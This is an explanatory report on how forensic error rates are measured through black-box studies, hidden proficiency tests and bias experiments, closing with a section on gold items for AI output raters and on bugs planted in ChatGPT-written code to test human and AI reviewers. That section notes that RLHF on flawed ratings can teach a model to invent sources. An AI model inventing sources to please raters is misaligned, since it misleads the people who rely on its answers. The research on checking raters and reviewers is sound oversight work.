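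Under this rule, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have an error rate of zero. Collaborative Testing Services, which sells declared proficiency tests, counted inconclusives as errors until about 1998. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) cites court testimony suggesting that high error rates in firearms tests were part of the reason for the change.

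PCAST preferred to drop inconclusive results when calculating error rates, because prosecutors usually present conclusive results to a jury. It gave the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusives and ten false identifications in 1,000 tests. Calling this a 1% error rate would be misleading, since every conclusion the method reached was wrong. Guyll and colleagues add that dropping inconclusives can help when researchers compare examiners across studies of different difficulty. But it also hides how often a method gives no answer, so an examiner who correctly identified one same-source pair and was inconclusive on the other 99 would appear perfect.

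Monson and colleagues name Heike Hofmann, Alicia Carriquiry and Susan Vanderplas among those who would count inconclusive results as errors, though as failures of the process rather than of the individual examiner. A court wants to know whether two bullets came from the same gun, and an inconclusive result leaves that question open. In the FBI and Ames study, examiners eliminated only 34% of the different-source bullets. If casework were similar, the examination would not help most people whose guns had not fired the bullet. Inconclusive results were also split unevenly between same-source and different-source items, which is suspicious because they should be about equally common in both groups if they depended only on how clear the marks were.

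Calling the resulting 66% a "false positive rate" would mislead a jury, though, because almost none of those answers were identifications. Itiel Dror and Glenn Langenburg have proposed counting an inconclusive as wrong only if a panel of experts thinks the evidence was good enough for a conclusion. Monson and colleagues reply that panels can be wrong. In a study of palm prints, examiners made 45 identifications where the consensus was exclusion, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them.

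The rate that leaves out inconclusives is the most relevant of the three for a jury that has heard an identification. It does not measure how often the method clears an innocent person. The share of different-source pairs that examiners eliminate is a better guide to that. Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by publishing all the counts, as Monson and Guyll and their colleagues did.

An inconclusive result can also be evidence that two cartridge cases came from different guns. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, it multiplied the odds of different guns by about 3 for Berettas and 56 for HiPoints. They therefore argue that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

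### Volunteers

Khan and Carriquiry, statisticians at Iowa State University, argue that no existing black-box study can give an error rate for a whole discipline. One reason is that the examiners volunteered. In other fields, people who volunteer for research often differ from those who don't, and a confident examiner may well be more willing to take a difficult test.

As an example, they say that the FBI and Ames study admitted only AFTE members in accredited public laboratories. They looked up 60 firearms experts who had been involved in court cases and found that only 38% were both AFTE members and public employees. But Monson and colleagues state that the study did not require AFTE membership, and 18 of the 157 participants who answered the question about accreditation worked in unaccredited laboratories. This weakens the example, though the examiners were still volunteers.

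Monson and colleagues reply that nobody has shown volunteers to be better examiners. Rules on human-subjects research required informed consent, so the researchers could not test examiners without their knowledge. They accept that knowing about the test may have made examiners more careful, but expect the lack of verification and the lower stakes to offset this, an assumption the study could not test.

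Ulery and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of all fingerprint examiners to draw a random sample from. Khan and Carriquiry propose starting with the membership lists of professional bodies and inviting people at random. Some would still refuse, but researchers would know how many. For a fuller list, Khan and Carriquiry suggest sampling court cases and identifying the experts who testified. They have tried this in one state and found it possible but difficult.

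### Missing answers

Many examiners who sign up for these studies never start, and others skip part of the test. In the 2011 fingerprint study, about a third of those who enrolled did not take part, but the rest answered nearly everything. In the FBI and Ames study, 256 examiners expressed interest and 173 took part. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that these 173 left at least 18% of their different-source bullet comparisons unanswered in the accuracy stage.

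When examiners drop out of a study simply because they are busy, the missing answers make the estimated error rate less precise but do not bias it. The published rate is too low, however, if examiners skip the comparisons they would have got wrong. This can also happen when they are busy, because an examiner with little time may do the easy comparisons and leave the rest.

The best evidence that error-prone examiners leave more of a test blank comes from a 2021 study of palm prints by Heidi Eldridge and colleagues. Of the 328 examiners who enrolled, only 185 gave a conclusion on at least one different-source pair, and those 185 gave no conclusion on 37% of such pairs. Khan and Carriquiry checked whether four traits that the study had linked to errors were also linked to leaving more than half the test blank. They found a link for working outside the United States (p = 0.049) and working in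 an unaccredited laboratory (p = 0.031), but not for being an inactive examiner or having unfinished formal training. This evidence is suggestive at most, because they ran four tests and the two positive results were close to the usual 0.05 threshold.

Khan and Carriquiry then used a simulation to show how much skipped comparisons could lower the observed error rate. It had 173 examiners, each given 20 different-source comparisons, and ten of the examiners made errors more than half the time. With no answers missing, the false positive rate was 3.6%. When examiners skipped 87% of the comparisons they would have got wrong, the observed rate fell to 0.7%, the same as in the real bullet study.

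The real examiners did not behave like the simulated ones. Khan and Carriquiry report that, in data the FBI team released later, every false identification of a bullet came from an examiner who had answered everything. So although the simulation shows that the true error rate can be much higher than a low published rate, it does not estimate the true rate for firearms examiners. Estimating that rate would require a list of the unanswered comparisons, which the FBI team has not released.

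Monson and colleagues had anticipated the objection and reported that examiners who withdrew were no less accurate than those who stayed. They used Fisher's exact test, which checks whether the counts in two groups differ by more than chance, and obtained a probability of 0.309. But the four error counts in their table are enough to produce that figure. Examiners who did fewer comparisons made no false positives and six false negatives, while those who did more made ten false positives and 27 false negatives. The test therefore shows only that the two groups made a similar mix of errors, not that they made errors equally often. The counts also add up to ten false positives and 33 false negatives, while the main results for bullets have 20 and 41.

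### A mix of pairs unlike casework

Researchers decide how many test pairs come from the same source, but no one knows the proportion in real cases. That proportion greatly affects the chance that an identification is wrong, although it does not by itself change the false positive rate. In the FBI and Ames study, examiners made 1,076 correct identifications of bullets and 20 false ones, so 1.8% of their identifications were wrong.

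Suppose examiners keep the same accuracy in casework, identifying 76.6% of same-source bullets and mistakenly identifying 0.7% of different-source ones. If half the comparisons are same-source, 0.9% of identifications will be wrong. That share rises to 7.6% if one comparison in ten is same-source, and to nearly half if one in 100 is. Ulery and colleagues explain that same-source pairs are much more common when detectives already have a suspect than when a computer search supplies the candidates. A single estimate of the chance that an identification is wrong therefore cannot apply to both kinds of case.

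The difficulty of the items may also differ from casework. Most participants who answered a survey by Ulery and colleagues thought the prints resembled those from real cases. Monson and colleagues believe their items were harder than most evidence, which would make their error rates an upper limit for casework. The marks may have been harder, but that does not settle the objections about who took part and which answers are missing.

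### How courts have used the figures

Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann (2018) observe that people who defend fingerprint examination usually cite the 0.1% rate from the 2011 study. According to Khan and Carriquiry, when lawyers dispute an error rate, judges nearly always find it low enough to favour admitting the evidence, as in *United States v. Cloud*, though *United States v. Shipp* is an exception. In May 2022, before the FBI and Ames results had appeared in a journal, the FBI Laboratory used them to tell an Illinois court that firearms examinations "enjoy a very low false positive rate".

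Monson and colleagues state that black-box studies assess a discipline and not any particular examiner. The figure therefore does not measure the reliability of the witness, which the court has to judge. Participants in these studies are anonymous, so a judge cannot find out whether the witness was among the majority who made no errors or the few who made several.

Other courts have been more sceptical. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled that a firearms examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's revolver. The majority doubted that the low published error rates applied to casework, partly because of how the studies had treated inconclusive results. The examiner could still have testified that the marks were consistent with the gun.

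Academics filed a brief with the Iowa Supreme Court in the case of Donnie Wyldes, whose conviction relied partly on cartridge cases. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Criminal Law Scholars, Scientists and Statisticians* (2024) argues that the usual error rate of about 1% is far too low and that firearms comparison should be inadmissible. It also cites later stages of the FBI and Ames study, in which examiners looked at the same items again and, by the brief's account, failed to repeat their conclusions between 21% and 70% of the time.

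The studies have had little influence in Canada so far. According to research by the law professor Sara Gordon, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada* (2026), Canadian courts have admitted firearms comparisons for nearly 100 years largely on examiners' own claims of reliability. Gordon said in The Canadian Press' *Some common forensics techniques aren't as reliable as courts presume* (2026) that judges and lawyers tend to assume such techniques are reliable.

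## What hidden tests have found

Fingerprint and firearms examiners made no false identifications in the published hidden tests, which come from the Houston Forensic Science Center and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. However, these tests are much smaller than the black-box studies, and Houston's firearms examiners gave no definite answer in about 40% of their comparisons. A laboratory with a false positive rate of 1% could easily have made no false identifications in the same tests.

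### Fingerprints in Houston

Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, followed 376 latent prints that Houston's quality division had sent through the laboratory in 144 hidden cases. Most cases contained one print, but some contained as many as 13. The sources of 302 prints were in the fingerprint database (AFIS). The sources of the other 74 were not, so the correct answer was that nobody in the database matched. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

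| Outcome | Source in the database | Source not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner named the right person | 124 | – |
| Examiner named the wrong person | 0 | 0 |
| Examiner reported no match, though the source was on the candidate list | 2 | – |
| Examiner reported no match, and the source was not on the list | 152 | 68 |
| Examiner did not search the print | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 302 | 74 |

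Examiners reached the correct answer for 192 of the 376 prints, or 51%. In most of the failures, the examiner never saw the right exemplar. For 152 prints, the true source was in the database but the search did not put it on the candidate list. The search did list the source for 126 other prints, and examiners recognised the match for 124 of these, or 98%.

Gardner and colleagues report a success rate of 41.7% (126 of 302) for the software. That total seems to include the 24 prints that examiners did not search. Without them, the rate is 45%.

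Both figures are lower than the researchers expected. The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE), a research centre at Iowa State University, funded the study. Its summary sheet, *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, gives an expected rate of 53.4%, based on the quality of the prints. The prints' average score on LQMetrics, an FBI program that rates print quality from 0 to 100, was also 53.4, so the researchers seem to have treated the score as the chance of a successful search. An FBI program's score may not predict how a county database performs, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The software may also not be the only cause, because the result of a search can depend on which minutiae the examiner marks, and CSAFE mentions possible limitations in how examiners use AFIS.

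Clearer prints gave much better results. CSAFE's sheet divides 373 of the prints into three groups by score:

| Quality score | Prints | Correct | Source in the database but missed | Not searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" (above 65) | 133 | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| "Bad" (45 to 65) | 114 | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
| "Ugly" (below 45) | 126 | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

In nearly all the misses that the sheet calls "false negatives", the search had not listed the true source, so the examiner had not excluded it. "Ugly" prints were about twice as likely as "good" ones to result in a miss. The sheet states that they were 370% more likely to lead to incorrect conclusions, but in Gardner and colleagues' own summary, the factor of 3.71 refers to inconclusive results, meaning prints that examiners did not search.

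The Houston laboratory gives the examiner a pass when the database search misses the source of a print, but in a real burglary the police would have received no name. A declared test that supplies both the latent print and the exemplars cannot reveal such a miss.

Most of the 124 correct answers were only preliminary matches. Hundl and colleagues report that six hidden cases had gone on to a full comparison by the end of 2018, and all six ended in correct identifications. Six cases are too few to show much about full comparisons.

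### Firearms in Houston

The firearms results cover 51 hidden cases that the laboratory completed between December 2015 and June 2021. They include 529 comparisons of items that had definitely come from the same gun or from different guns. Neuman and colleagues report no false identifications and no false eliminations:

| Items compared | Comparisons | Correct and definite | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
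| Bullets, same gun | 192 | 83 (43%) | 109 (57%) |
| Bullets, different guns | 72 | 13 (18%) | 59 (82%) |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 194 | 184 (95%) | 10 (5%) |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 71 | 24 (34%) | 47 (66%) |
| All, same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) |
| All, different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) |

*Preliminary results from blind quality* (2022), a post on a blog about forensic science and the law, criticizes Neuman and colleagues' paper for never clearly stating the usual measures of a test's validity. These are sensitivity, the share of same-source pairs that examiners identify, and specificity, the share of different-source pairs that they eliminate. The counts give a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 26%, so when two items came from different guns, examiners established this only about a quarter of the time.

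Bullets were harder to compare than cartridge cases because only the barrel marks a bullet, whereas several parts of the gun mark the case. Examiners can also usually see the ammunition brand on a cartridge case and fire the same brand for comparison. All 13 eliminations of bullets were based on class characteristics, such as the number of grooves, so examiners in these tests never used the fine marks on bullets to rule out a gun of the same class.

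An inconclusive result can still be informative. For cartridge cases, inconclusive results were about 13 times as common when the guns were different (66%) as when they were the same (5%). For bullets, they were only 1.4 times as common, so they were weak evidence that the guns were different.

Neuman and colleagues found no link between inconclusive answers and an examiner's experience or original training. They attribute the differences between examiners to the number of bullets each received, but this does not fully explain the figures. One examiner was inconclusive in 58% of 148 comparisons and another in 31% of 105. Bullets made up 47% of the first examiner's comparisons and 41% of the second's, and the shares of different-source pairs were also similar. These examiners handled only nine and eight cases, so a few badly damaged bullets could explain the gap. The examiners may also have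 required different amounts of agreement before identifying a bullet.

The paper also reports that using two guns of the same class did not make inconclusive answers more common. It places 278 comparisons in this group and states that the true answer for them is elimination, but only 143 comparisons in the whole study involved different guns. The comparisons seem to have been grouped by case rather than by the pair being compared, so this result cannot show whether examiners found similar guns harder to tell apart.

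Nicholas Scurich, a professor of psychology and criminology, worked with Houston's director, Peter Stout, and Stout's colleagues on a closer analysis of the inconclusive results, published in 2025. According to Undark (2026), results differed when examiners had recognised a case as a test, and they seemed to answer "inconclusive" more often. If so, recognising a test can lead examiners to give inconclusive answers in place of errors they would otherwise have made. The comparison probably rests on few cases, since examiners had recognised only three of the first 25 firearms tests.

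### The Dutch firearms tests

The Netherlands Forensic Institute ran a small trial before the one with the questionnaires. Between 2010 and 2012, police agencies submitted ten made-up cases under the supervision of the University of Amsterdam. Examiners drew 29 conclusions, 19 about items from the same gun and ten about items from different guns. *Design and results of an exploratory double blind testing program* (Kerkhof, Stoel and colleagues, 2015) reports that every conclusion supported the true answer.

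The later trial's 21 test cases produced 53 conclusions, 31 same-source and 22 different-source, and again none was wrong. Police had deliberately damaged some of the cartridge cases, for example by driving over them, and had corroded some of the cartridges with salt water. The examiners did not assign any of the 137 cartridge cases to the wrong gun.

Kerkhoff and colleagues calculated that finding no errors in 53 conclusions is compatible with an error rate of up to 6.8%. Without the three tests that examiners recognised, 39 conclusions remain, and the same method gives an upper limit of 9%. Only 13 of the 39 concerned different guns, and for those the upper limit is 23%.

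The trial was also not completely blind in one of its harder tests, because an examiner asked for a second opinion from a colleague who had helped plan the trial and suspected that the case was a test. The cartridge cases in this test came from two different pistols, but several fine lines on them matched, which gave some support to the wrong answer that they came from the same pistol. The examiners relied on differences in other marks.

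The Dutch examiners sorted all the cartridge cases correctly, while Houston's examiners reported two-thirds of their comparisons between cartridge cases from different guns as inconclusive. The difference may come partly from how strong a claim the examiners had to make. The Dutch trial used a type of case that calls for a brief examination, after which the examiner reports only what the results "indicate". A Houston examiner who eliminates a pair claims that it is practically impossible that one gun fired both items. An examiner could see differences that support the Dutch statement but not the Houston one.

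### Blood alcohol

Blood alcohol tests produce a number, so hidden cases can be used to measure how far even a correct result is from the true value. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* covers 317 hidden cases from September 2015 to July 2018. Analysts found no alcohol in any of the 89 alcohol-free samples. In the 228 samples with alcohol, average results were 0.4% to 6.3% below the target, depending on the concentration. These differences were within the laboratory's stated uncertainty of about 9%.

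The largest percentage difference was at the legal driving limit of 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres. Results for those samples ranged from 0.073 to 0.078, so the laboratory reported them all as below the limit. All were within the accepted margin, but a simple pass or fail would not show a consistent difference in one direction, which in this case favours drivers. The researchers found that alcohol loss from the tubes was negligible and that results did not depend significantly on the analyst, the instrument or the pipette.

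### What a record of zero errors proves

Even an examiner who makes mistakes will often complete a short series of tests without one. If the true error rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For Houston's firearms tests, the answer depends on how one scores inconclusives, which also caused the dispute over the black-box studies. The table applies the three scoring rules to the 529 comparisons:

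| Treatment of inconclusives | Different-source errors | 95% upper limit | Same-source errors | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 0 of 143 | 2.1% | 0 of 386 | 0.8% |
| Drop them | 0 of 37 | 7.8% | 0 of 267 | 1.1% |
| Count them as errors | 106 of 143 (74%) | 80% | 119 of 386 (31%) | 35% |

Over all 529 comparisons, the error rate is 0% if inconclusive results count as correct or are excluded, and 43% if they count as errors. Neuman and colleagues give the inconclusive rate as 40.3% because they also include 29 items, mostly fragments, that examiners correctly judged unfit for comparison.

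The 2.1% limit is reasonable for how often examiners falsely identify different-source pairs, since they could have made a false identification in any of the 143 comparisons. But they reached no definite conclusion in 106 of them. The reliability of their definite conclusions about different-source pairs can be judged only from the other 37, which are compatible with an error rate of up to 7.8%.

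The hidden tests also cannot show whether examiners do better or worse in casework than in the black-box studies. If examiners' actual false positive rate in casework were 0.9%, the rate in the largest recent study of cartridge cases, they would still have a 27% chance of making no false identifications in 143 comparisons.

For fingerprints, the relevant count is the 220 searches in which the candidate list contained only people who had not left the print. The examiners rejected every candidate, so the 95% upper limit on the rate of false identifications is about 1.4% per search. The searches used a local database, where close look-alikes are rarer than in a national one.

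All these limits are too optimistic because the comparisons are not independent. One of the Dutch tests, for example, contained three cartridge cases from one pistol, three from another and one from a third. Comparing every pair would take 21 comparisons, 15 of them different-source. But an examiner who mistook the marks of the first two pistols for the marks of one gun would get nine of those 15 wrong at once. Kerkhoff and colleagues therefore counted five conclusions for this test, two same-source and three different-source.

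Houston counted comparisons, so one bullet can appear in its results many times. The 143 different-source comparisons came from 51 cases, some of which involved only one gun. If the errors in a case always occurred together, the number of cases would matter more than the number of comparisons. The upper limit on the error rate would then be 5.7% per case, even if all 51 cases had included different guns. The true effect of clustering is probably between complete independence and complete dependence, but it cannot be calculated from the published tables.

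The same problem affects the 37 eliminations. If several came from one pair of guns with different class characteristics, the examiners may have made one easy decision and repeated it. The results also come from only 11 examiners. In the black-box studies a few people made most of the errors, so a group of 11 could easily include no one that error-prone.

### How many tests a laboratory would need

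The same formula shows how many different-source tests a laboratory needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error:

| True error rate | Different-source tests needed | Time at ten tests a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6 months |
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 years |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 25 years |

The best-known fingerprint study found a false positive rate of about 0.1%. If that rate holds in Houston, the laboratory might wait decades to see one false positive, and one would not be enough to estimate the rate. The laboratory would need about 15,000 tests to estimate a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, which would take 128 years at ten tests a month.

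These times assume that every test can produce a false positive. In Houston's hidden fingerprint cases, only one print in five had no source in the database, though failed searches provided more chances for a false positive. The firearms section completed its 143 different-source comparisons in five and a half years. At that pace, 3,000 comparisons would take about 115 years, even if all were independent.

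Houston now seems to fall far short of its 2018 target of ten hidden print comparisons a month. A chart in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) appears to show that it submitted about nine in all of 2025, a rate at which 3,000 tests would take more than 300 years. The chart also appears to show about 12 hidden firearms cases that year.

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that Houston's programme will provide the error rates that judges are supposed to consider. This is realistic for blood alcohol, where the laboratory has run hundreds of tests and each gives a measurement. One laboratory cannot produce a precise rate of false identifications for fingerprints or bullets soon enough to be useful. Forty laboratories that each ran ten different-source tests a month would complete 3,000 in less than eight months, although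 differences in their procedures would make the combined rate harder to interpret.

A single laboratory can still find large problems. An examiner who makes a mistake in one test out of ten has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake over 29 tests, which takes about two and a half years at one test a month. A whole section with a 5% error rate, tested ten times a month, would probably make an error within six months.

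### Criticisms of how Houston scores its tests

The laboratory makes and scores its own tests. In firearms, the manager of the section being tested provides the expected answers and may share the examiners' habits. An outsider applying the same standards might accept fewer of the inconclusive answers.

Incomplete records make this hard to check. Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory did not consistently record which items it expected to be inconclusive, or which gun it had used to make each one. So nobody can now compare all 225 inconclusive answers with a prediction the manager made beforehand. They recommend that the laboratory record or mark such items in future. An outside reviewer could then compare the prediction with the result.

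**A result can be "satisfactory" without matching the true answer.** Houston's firearms section accepts an inconclusive answer if it is "technically sound", even though the items did come from either the same gun or different guns. Neuman and colleagues defend this, saying that the section's standards allow the answer and that some items were too damaged for a firm conclusion. They chose hard cases because they would have learned little more from easy ones than from declared tests. They warn that the inconclusive rate may therefore differ from the rate in casework, and that forcing examiners to choose between identification and elimination could cause errors.

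Neuman and colleagues compare an inconclusive result to the detection limit in toxicology, the smallest amount of a drug that an instrument can find. The comparison is a good defence of the examiners, but a weaker defence of a claim that the tests prove the method accurate. Toxicologists establish the detection limit by testing known amounts. Houston has not done the equivalent, which would be to send examiners bullets with known degrees of damage and find the point at which they can no longer make an identification. Neuman and colleagues also concede that an inconclusive answer could indicate "a form of error in the analytical process".

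Each result is the shared conclusion of two examiners. Neuman and colleagues note that Houston scores declared tests in the same way. The shared conclusion is a fair measure of the laboratory's output, but not of an individual examiner's accuracy.

It also matters whether the second examiner works independently. In Houston's ordinary cases, the second examiner can see the first one's conclusion. From 2018, when the section introduced its policy on disagreements, to June 2021, the hidden tests led to only one recorded disagreement about a conclusion. One examiner thought two distorted bullets were inconclusive, while the other identified them as coming from the same gun. They settled on inconclusive, although the same gun had fired both. Examiners disagreed in eight of the section's first 40 blind verifications. The cases differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that second examiners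 often accept a conclusion they can see.

### The faults that the tests exposed

The hidden tests have revealed more problems in procedures than in comparisons:

- An analyst copied text messages from a mobile phone but captured only part of them because of their format. The laboratory then rewrote its instructions for extracting messages manually.
- A supervisor and an analyst overlooked a request for fingerprint work on drug packaging.
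- Searches of the local fingerprint database often failed to list the right person.
- The police often made mistakes in packaging and labelling real evidence.

Hundl and colleagues describe all 901 cases completed by the end of 2018 as satisfactory, and attribute every unexpected result to how the samples were prepared. Yet the drug analyst had made the requested fingerprint work impossible, and the phone analyst had returned only some of the messages. In some cases rated satisfactory, then, the laboratory did not deliver everything the police had supposedly asked for. Also publishing a count of such faults would give a more accurate picture of the laboratory.

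Some of the problems were in the tests themselves. The quality division once resubmitted a cigarette dipped in the drug PCP, but too little of the drug remained for the analyst to detect. A supervisor had to repeat the analysis to find out whether the problem was with the analyst's work or the sample.

The laboratory made a more serious mistake when, despite its safeguards, it accidentally uploaded two test profiles to CODIS, the national DNA database. It reported the uploads in 2025 to its state regulator, the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025), which accepted its analysis and corrections and took no further action. Hidden testing can therefore contaminate the records that investigators use, even in a laboratory with years of experience.

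### When examiners unknowingly re-examined their own cases

Houston's hidden fingerprint cases involve burglaries and other minor crimes, and nothing in the published results suggests that the case details point towards a wrong answer. These cases do not test whether misleading case information changes an examiner's conclusion. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005) tried to test this with a covert experiment, reported in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*.

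The researchers tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested within the next 12 months, without knowing when. For each examiner, the researchers secretly obtained from the archives a pair of prints that the examiner had identified as a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

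A colleague then gave each examiner their own old pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case. None of the five had seen Brandon Mayfield's print, so they could not tell that this was false. The colleague asked whether the prints contained enough information for a decision and, if so, whether they matched. The examiners could take as long as they liked and use their normal equipment. They were told to ignore the story and judge only the prints.

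Only one examiner identified the pair again. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. David Charlton, one of the researchers, supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory and had been certain that nobody would change their mind, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

Only five examiners were tested, so a result of four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%. Dror and colleagues reply that comparing examiners with their own earlier decisions removes differences between people. They add that if they had tested 50 examiners and all the additional ones had been consistent, roughly 10% would still have changed their conclusions (4 out of 50 is 8%). This is a fair argument that the problem is not negligible, provided the five were not unusually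 easy to influence, but it does not support the claim that 80% of examiners would change their minds.

The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness than the sample size. No examiners re-examined their old prints without a story, so some might have changed their conclusions anyway. The story was also extreme, since examiners were told that the match was a famous mistake. They did not know they were being tested, but they also did not think they were working on a live case, and an examiner may be less careful when no suspect's freedom depends on the answer.

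The follow-up corrected some of these problems. Charlton (2011), in *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science*, describes how six other examiners each received eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, 48 trials in all. The examiners had originally judged half of the pairs to be matches and excluded the other half. Half of the pairs were difficult. Half came with ordinary but misleading information, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime, and half came with no background information. The laboratory directors told the examiners that their answers were for an "assessment project" about problematic prints. The examiners therefore knew that someone would assess their answers, but not that they had seen the prints before.

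The examiners changed six conclusions:

| Earlier conclusion | Changed with a misleading story | Changed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Exclusion | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Total | 4 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

Four of the six examiners changed at least one conclusion, and one changed three. Five of the six changes involved difficult pairs. Charlton attributes the four changes in the left-hand column to the misleading stories, but examiners also changed two conclusions in trials without a story. Even if the stories had no effect, there would be about a one in three chance that at least four of the six changes fell in trials with one. The follow-up alone is therefore weak evidence that ordinary case information influences examiners.

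The results give even less support to the fear that information suggesting guilt leads examiners to identify an innocent person. In 12 trials, examiners received information, such as a confession, suggesting that a pair they had once excluded was a match, and none changed to an identification. The only change from exclusion to identification happened in a trial without such information. Both experiments mainly found that examiners may withdraw an identification when they hear that it is wrong. A smaller effect toward identification could easily go undetected in 12 trials.

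The two conclusions that changed without a story may be the more important finding, because they suggest that an examiner can judge the same prints differently at different times, even without new information. But as Charlton notes, the examiners had gained experience since the original cases and had first seen the prints in a different setting, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change was due to chance.

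Some practitioners rejected the idea of bias. In a 2007 letter, Martin Leadbetter, chairman of the Fingerprint Society, wrote that an examiner who could be swayed by stories or gory images was either incapable of the work or so immature that he or she "should seek employment at Disneyland". Leadbetter was assuming that good examiners are immune to bias, which the experiments were meant to test. A laboratory could run more trials by sending examiners their own old cases under new case numbers, some with a misleading story and some without.

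## Hidden test items for people who rate AI output

Companies that build AI models pay people to rate the models' answers. Raters either score one answer at a time or pick the better of two, the formats that Kovatchev (2025) compares. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts what raters will approve, and then train the AI model to score well with the reward model. If raters tend to approve answers that cite invented sources, this training will encourage the model to invent more sources. A mistake that many raters share can therefore affect what a model tells millions of people, whereas a fingerprint examiner's mistake usually affects one case.

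### How gold items work

Data labelling, which includes rating AI output, already uses hidden tests called gold items, which are questions with known answers mixed unmarked into ordinary work. Platforms also call them control tasks, benchmarks or honeypots. Writing them by hand is slow. In *Programmatic Gold* (2011), Oleson and colleagues at the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower described a way to generate them by altering correct items to include mistakes workers often make.

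Gold items were soon used to check people who rate AI output. When OpenAI collected human preferences to fine-tune its early language model GPT-2, its contractor Scale AI asked trusted labellers to create hidden "golden" tasks. The project needed about 5,000 labels an hour, according to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*.

Most gold items are ordinary items that someone trusted has already answered. On the labelling platform Ango Hub, a project manager marks a task with verified answers, and the software mixes blank copies of it into everyone's work, according to iMerit's *Benchmarks*. Heeba Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a project that transcribes and translates calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. A call in that project can serve as gold once doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator have done all of its annotations.

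Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, looked for gold items among pairs of AI answers. They argue that a gold item needs a nearly certain answer and has to look like the rest of the work. To find candidates, they use a reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer the first answer, and choose the pairs for which that probability is closest to 0 or 1. In most of the six datasets they tried, among the 10% of pairs with the most extreme probabilities, the model's predictions matched human raters' choices more than 90% of the time.

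Platforms insert gold items at similar rates. By default, Ango Hub gives each new task a 10% chance of being one. Labelbox's *Benchmark* describes a queue that starts with five gold items, after which each task has the same 10% chance. Khan's team hides three gold items in every batch of 30 calls. Houston's target for hidden cases was 5%.

Ango Hub scores a question with one right choice by checking whether the rater chose it. If several options can apply, it gives partial credit by dividing the number of options in both the rater's answer and the answer key by the number in either one. It then averages the scores. It has no built-in score for rankings, although developers often ask raters to rank several answers. Khan's team freezes a copy of the answer key when a gold call enters a batch, so a doctor's later correction cannot change an old score.

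A worker can lose the job because of a low score. In an example from the documentation of Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, workers get their first score after seven gold items, and anyone below 75% loses access to the project. Seven items are too few for a fair decision. A worker has to get at least six right to stay. On questions with two choices, someone who guesses every time has a 6% chance of staying, while a careful worker who is right 90% of the time has a 15% chance of being removed.

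A pass mark of 75% is also less demanding than it sounds. One of the models that Liu and colleagues use describes a rater who gives a considered answer with probability *θ* and otherwise picks at random. If the considered answers to gold items are always right, then on a two-choice item

chance of a correct answer = *θ* + (1 − *θ*)/2 = (1 + *θ*)/2

A rater who scores 75% may therefore have guessed on half the items.

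Liu and colleagues propose paying a bonus to workers who pass, but workers may then do just enough to earn it. In their analysis, the random variation in who gets the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold items, so going from 25 gold items to 100 cuts it by a little more than half. It would shrink far faster if workers did not adjust their effort.

In an experiment with 90 workers, Liu and colleagues compared gold items that looked like ordinary ones with items that contained an instruction to select a particular option. Workers who passed every check did better on the rest of the work than those who failed one, and this gap was wider with the ordinary-looking items. Ordinary-looking items are therefore better for finding careless workers, but the experiment does not show that they make anyone more careful. Workers can learn to recognise gold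 items, and their scores on those items then overstate how well they do the rest of the work.

### Planted bugs in AI-written code

A gold item usually shows whether a rater is paying attention. Researchers have also planted flaws in AI output to test whether even attentive people notice them. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.

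Other contractors then reviewed the code. They came from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and look things up. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code, each caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. The contractors who planted the bugs had tried to choose ones that AI critics would miss, which makes the models' lead more convincing.

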